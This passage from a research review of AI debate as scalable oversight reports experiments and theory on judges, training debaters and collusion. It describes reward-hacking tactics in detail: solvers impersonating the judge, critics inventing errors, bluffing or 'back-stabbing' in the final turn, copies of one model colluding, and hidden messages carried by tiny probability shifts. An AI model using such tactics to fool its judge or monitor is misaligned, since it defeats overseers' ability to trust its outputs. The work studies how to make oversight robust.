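| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
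| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 |

Three of these ten changes are statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with one. The study's title is therefore too broad. It fits Claude Sonnet 4, the only model the researchers also tested with consultancy, for which debate was no better than consultancy. It also fits the three small open models, none of which improved significantly. Without an assigned belief, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

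The assigned beliefs make the comparison with people harder to interpret. Each model had instructions to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false answer may have found the debate unconvincing or may have been following the first instruction. Without assigned beliefs, every model in the table was more accurate after the debate than the human judges were. The experiment shows that people with little prior knowledge can learn from a debate, but not that they are better judges than models that start with the same knowledge.

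Increasing a panel of model judges from three to seven did not reliably improve results. When the judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and discussed the debate, those in the minority often gave way to the majority. In panels of three, judges who alone held the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while judges who alone held the wrong answer abandoned it 18% of the time. When panels had a mixture of models and assigned personalities, this pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%.

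### Is the truth easier to defend?

Debate relies on an assumption made in 2018 that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The experiments on questions with known answers give this assumption some support. Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and that this advantage grew with the debaters' skill. Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for every debater they tested, but it grew less consistently with skill.

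With a single adviser, the advantage is much weaker. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Arguing for the truth helped the model only when people started out very confident of their own answer. Without feedback on their final answers, participants were persuaded 48% of the time by an adviser that was always wrong and 38% of the time by one that was always right. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. The study did not test debates, but its result agrees with that of the consultancies run by Carro and colleagues, where people changed their minds in both directions about equally often.

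A debater that defends a false answer isn't necessarily lying, because it may believe the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied the effect of belief using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models 300 questions, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated both sides of each question before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

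All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinion. The same was true in consultancy, so the effect doesn't depend on having an opponent. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told the debater's opinion, it rated those that contradicted that opinion as clearer and more relevant. They also tended to contain more evidence.

One possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. It chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing, which suggests that it often decided based on its own view. If models from different companies tend to have similar moral views, a debater defending its own opinion would often be defending the judge's too. The experiment can't separate this effect from any advantage debaters get from believing what they argue.

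Carro and colleagues interpret their result as support for the assumption that lying is harder, but it supports a narrower claim. If models argue best for what they believe, debate should help expose a model that knowingly defends a falsehood. It would not help with a falsehood that both copies of a model sincerely believe, because the debater assigned to the truth would then be arguing against its own opinion.

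When the models could choose a side, they also often argued against their own opinion if the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with it. Developers had trained all of these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending claims they didn't believe. Training a model to win debates could remove this handicap.

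## Training a language model by debate

The judge's weaknesses matter much more when developers train models by debate, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei intended, than when they test existing models. A model that is only prompted to debate may never find the kind of argument that fools a particular judge, but training rewards whatever wins, so a trick that works once becomes more common.

The earliest attempts used reading comprehension questions and told each debater which answer to defend. Radhakrishnan's experiments at Anthropic in 2023 did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model by having it debate itself, and this made judges more accurate. Training a consultant, which tries to persuade the judge without an opponent, did not help. These projects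 couldn't show whether debate improves a model's own answers, because they measured only the judge's verdicts and the debaters didn't choose which answer to defend.

In 2026 several groups dropped the assigned answers. One debater now writes its own solution to a problem, and the other criticises it.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, developers train a language model by having another model, the judge, score its work. This is useful for tasks where no program can check the result, but the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this. They used mathematics problems similar to those in American high school competitions. They kept the known answers out of the debate training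 and used them only to measure how often the judge was wrong.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged and could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The larger model began slightly below that level and soon rose above it.

1. Alice reads the problem, reasons in private and writes a solution.
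2. Bob reads the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour. If six of the eight favour her, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

For each problem, the training program picks one turn of the debate at random, say Bob's, and keeps everything before it fixed. It then generates several versions of Bob's critique, gets the judge's verdict on each, and makes the model more likely to produce the versions that received higher rewards.

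Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other training methods. The baseline had no Bob, and the judge scored Alice's solution directly. In the other method, a program rewarded Alice for matching the known answer, which shows roughly what the model could achieve with a perfect judge.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
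| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. The gain is only two percentage points, and the statistics behind it are a little too favourable. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The figures also combine three baseline runs and four debate runs with different word limits or instructions, and only one run used known answers.

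More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak when she trained with Bob, but fell after peaking when she trained without him, even as her reward kept rising. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't tell when to stop training.

To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient. It equals 1 if the judge is always right and 0 if its verdicts have no relation to the truth. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that it rejects. The coefficient is

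$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Suppose Alice solves 75 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 5 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.73. After more training, she still solves 75, but she has learned to sound convincing, and the judge accepts 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, while the coefficient falls to 0.34. In the actual baseline runs, the coefficient declined steadily, but it remained stable for much longer with Bob.

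To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. This complicates the comparison, because slower training could delay reward hacking even if Bob contributed nothing. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, since Alice and Bob both seem to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training. The researchers checked this by playing versions of each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of the other.

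### What Alice and Bob learned

In the baseline runs, Alice learned to insert comments in which she pretended to be the judge or an opponent. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

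Such tricks spread easily because they work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical method helps with only some. Kenton and colleagues found support for this when they trained models on a fifth of the problems. The model trained on known answers earned much less reward on new problems than on those it had practised, while the gap was smaller for the model trained to please the judge.

The researchers also tried two remedies that did not use a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking than in the baseline. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

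With Bob in the game, Alice no longer impersonated the judge, although she still took shortcuts. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did. In some runs he was told to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and in others to make the strongest case against Alice, but he ended up behaving the same way in both.

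Without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper, reports that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalising critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words Bob used more bold type and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic who exploits the judge unless the rules restrain it. A word limit is a crude way to do this, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

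Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not worry much about Bob's honesty, because after training they keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob matters only through his effect on her. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Bob also has the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before he writes, while she must prepare for any critique he might choose. They think this makes the protocol conservative, since Alice has to be very convincing to win. But they were not happy with what Bob wrote, which included demands in capital letters that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw.

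Training an honest critic was also hard. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and used the known answers to reward Bob. He learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well when they rewarded him for giving the right verdict himself, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of it, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for him to learn from.

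### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They also added a third turn in which Alice answers Bob. The judge's verdicts deteriorated fastest without Bob, more slowly with him and most slowly with the rebuttal. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Training under the weak judge with the rebuttal produced nearly the same accuracy as training under the ordinary judge without it. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge, because its verdicts stayed accurate without one.

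This differs from the experiments with untrained debaters, in which Elasky and colleagues found that judges almost always gave the same verdict with or without the later speeches. One possible reason for the difference is that Bob had learned to bluff. Under the weak judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and a rebuttal gave her a chance to answer. Alice responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations of her own, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics.

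### Why other experiments came out differently

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with smaller open models. Qwen3-30B solved competition mathematics problems and criticised the solutions, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged. In the longer of the two debate formats, the critic spoke twice, with a rebuttal in between. With this judge, solutions improved more under debate than in the single-player baseline, but less than when training used known answers.

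After about 50 training steps, however, the judge began to reject correct solutions far more often. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, for example by saying that it fell short of a complete proof. In the longer format, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab" strategy. They blame the design of the game, in which the critic earns nothing for honesty and has the last word.

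Solutions were able to keep improving while the judge got worse because training depended on their relative rewards. For each problem, Wells and colleagues generated eight debates and compared each solution's reward with the average of the eight. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, most correct solutions lose, but they still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training favours them. If the critic won every time, all eight solutions would earn the same reward and the solver would learn nothing. This may be part of what went wrong in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

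These results come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues say they put more work into the prompts for debate than into the baseline prompts. When Qwen3-30B also served as the judge, the differences between the kinds of training largely disappeared, because the model could already judge the solutions almost perfectly without help at the start.

Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training without changing any model's weights. For each problem, they had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. At roughly 52,500 model calls, this cost about $500 per problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the best of $n$ randomly drawn solutions, according to the judge. If a pool has $N$ solutions and one of them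 ranks $r$-th from the bottom, the chance of choosing it is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

For the top solution in a pool of 50, this probability is 2% when $n=1$, 18% when $n=10$ and 33% when $n=20$. A larger $n$ therefore represents more training. The same formula with the ranking reversed lets the critic choose the critiques that hurt the solver most. This let the researchers strengthen each player separately, which is difficult when one network plays both.

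Choosing solutions to programming problems by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, which is consistent with reward hacking. Adding a critic reversed the decline. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Letting the solver reason for the length of a debate didn't produce the same gains on programming problems or puzzles, but it worked better than debate on formal proofs.

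Strengthening the critic made no clear difference, however, and most of the benefit came from having any critic at all. Gould and colleagues don't regard this as settled, because the main tests covered only 28 problems and the estimates became noisier as they strengthened the critic. They also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so a critic would sometimes announce several flaws, realise that they weren't flaws, and only then find the real one, by which time the judge had reason to doubt the critic.

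| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mathematics, with room to improve | Mathematics, mostly within the model's reach | Programs, visual puzzles, formal proofs |
| Method | Training | Training | Choosing among samples |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, roughly 550 words | No comparable word limit |
| Effect on solutions | Higher peak, which lasted | Better than the baseline with the weak judge | Better with a critic in most tests |
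| Effect of optimising the critic | Useful, once critiques were short | Spurious objections, more rejections of correct solutions | No clear difference |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Wells and colleagues mainly to the difficulty of the task. Qwen3-30B could already solve and judge most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement. When a critic has few real errors to find, it can win only by inventing some. The word limit probably matters at least as much, because DeepMind's critic also overwhelmed the judge on the harder problems before the researchers introduced a limit.

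Gould and colleagues found that a fixed critic was good enough, but in DeepMind's preliminary tests a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Training may explain the difference. Over many training steps, a solver can discover a trick that gets past a fixed critic and judge on every problem, whereas choosing among 50 existing solutions to one problem can only turn up tricks those solutions already contain. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this kind of learning across problems.

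In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train models in the prover-estimator protocol. The questions were about long texts and had checkable answers. They report that the incentives were misaligned even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Learning from verdicts alone

The theory of debate usually takes the judge's behaviour as given and assumes that the debaters know it or can query it freely, whereas in training they have to discover it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think this approach neglects the main issue. They argue that no physical computer is likely to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, so an AI system's advantage over people will probably lie in what it has learned about the world.

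In this model, each round begins with a new question. The Proposer predicts the answer, "yes" or "no", and exchanges arguments with the Responder. The judge then applies a fixed rule to the exchange to reach a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible rules but not which one the judge uses. They see the verdict but never the correct answer, and every wrong prediction counts as a mistake even if no one notices it.

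Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases opposing debaters can never learn, while cooperating ones need only a constant number of mistakes. For example, suppose the correct answer is the same for every question, but the debaters don't know whether it is "yes" or "no". For each question, one in a million of the Proposer's possible arguments makes the judge give the correct answer whatever the Responder says, and it is a different argument each time. After any other argument, the Responder has three possible replies. One makes the judge say "yes", one makes it say "no", and one makes it give the correct answer.

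A Responder who wants to win uses whichever reply contradicts the Proposer. The verdict is then always the opposite of the Proposer's prediction, so it contains no information about the truth. In the worst case, the Proposer never tries a decisive argument and never learns. A cooperating Responder would use the third reply in the first round, and the pair would make at most one mistake.

Cooperation here means that both debaters want the correct answer, which developers can't assume about the models they are training. Still, the result shows that a critic who always tries to win may withhold the information the solver needs. Lechner and colleagues also argue that wins and losses are a poor objective while the debaters are still learning the judge's rule. They suggest an objective based on regret, which in learning theory measures how far a player falls short of what it could have achieved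 in hindsight.

They then let the judge make mistakes. For every constant $d>1$, there are problems on which cooperating debaters can make at most $d$ mistakes if the judge always follows its rule, but must make on the order of $dk$ if it misjudges $k$ rounds. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every prediction and $k$ of the labels are wrong, the learner can keep its mistakes to $k+O(\sqrt{kL}+L)$. $L$ measures the complexity of what the learner has to learn.

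Suppose the judge gets 1,000 of 100,000 rounds wrong, and $d$ and $L$ are both 20. Ignoring constant factors, the ordinary learner makes about 1,160 mistakes, so its error rate is close to the judge's 1%. The debaters make about 20,000 mistakes, an error rate of 20%. They never see a correct answer, so they cannot directly tell when a verdict is wrong.

Lechner and colleagues describe what can happen on the worst problems, but training may often go better. Wells and colleagues used a weak judge that gave a great many wrong verdicts, yet the solutions improved. The judge's mistakes were mostly rejections of correct solutions, which slow learning but don't reward errors.

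### One model on both sides

In most of these experiments, the two debaters are the same network with different instructions, so they could make the same mistakes or agree to deceive the judge.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. The rewards encourage this, since Bob gets more for exposing an error than for staying silent. But training can reinforce only what a model sometimes does. If Bob never exposed Alice's errors, all his critiques would get the same reward, and training would have nothing to strengthen. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore want to begin with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and train them not to start. They would not rely on an untrained debate to monitor a model that developers already distrust.

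Kenton and colleagues tested a mild form of misalignment by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. At first she complied, and sometimes gave herself away by mentioning the instruction in her solution. By the end of training she ignored it and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. The same thing happened without Bob, however, so we can learn little from it about the value of an opponent. With the weak judge, the researchers also instructed Bob to argue for the wrong verdict. He kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing him, but Alice's accuracy still improved. An instruction in a prompt is also much easier to override than an aim acquired in training, and the researchers left tests of such aims for later work.

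Two copies of a model can also share a mistake without any intent to deceive, and a judge from the same family of models may miss it too. Asking the judge eight times reduces random errors but not shared ones. One concern in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post on debates about code, is that a critic from the judge's own family could systematically miss the same errors as the judge. The critic and the judge came from the same family in all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested.

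On DeepMind's mathematics problems, the mistakes were at least partly avoidable, since Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions when the researchers used the known answers to reward him. Without those answers, he can learn only from what the judge accepts. Using a different model as the critic might expose more errors, but Irving has pointed out that the debaters need similar knowledge.

How much of this developers can get right in time depends partly on how hard alignment is in general. Irving, now chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, publicly debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of current approaches to alignment, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to the *Transcript* posted by gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky said early in the debate that aligning superhuman AI is probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or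 anything close to them. Irving signalled with his hand that he strongly disagreed. The difficulty of alignment matters for debate training because the method assumes that developers can start with models that don't collude, choose a judge that favours the truth often enough, and notice when either assumption fails.

### Honest debaters with other aims

Even if both debaters are honest and the verdict is correct, a debater can use the transcript for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows this for the 2023 protocol in which Alice states how likely people are to answer "yes" to each question. The verifier can check her figures only approximately, so errors below about 0.17 percentage points usually go unpunished, even when the Lipschitz constant $K$ is 1.

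Suppose Alice is reviewing a contract and also wants to influence what the reader thinks of the supplier. She can shift every probability slightly up to convey one message, or slightly down to convey the opposite. Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge safely, and together the shifts needn't change the verdict. Each shift carries very little information, which grows with the square of the shift's size. But the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and a long review may have thousands.

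Holland and colleagues suggest that the cross-examiner also look for small errors that persist over several rounds. This leaves Alice less room for such shifts but requires more work from the verifier. It limits only this strategy, and Alice could still choose which true points to make and in what order.
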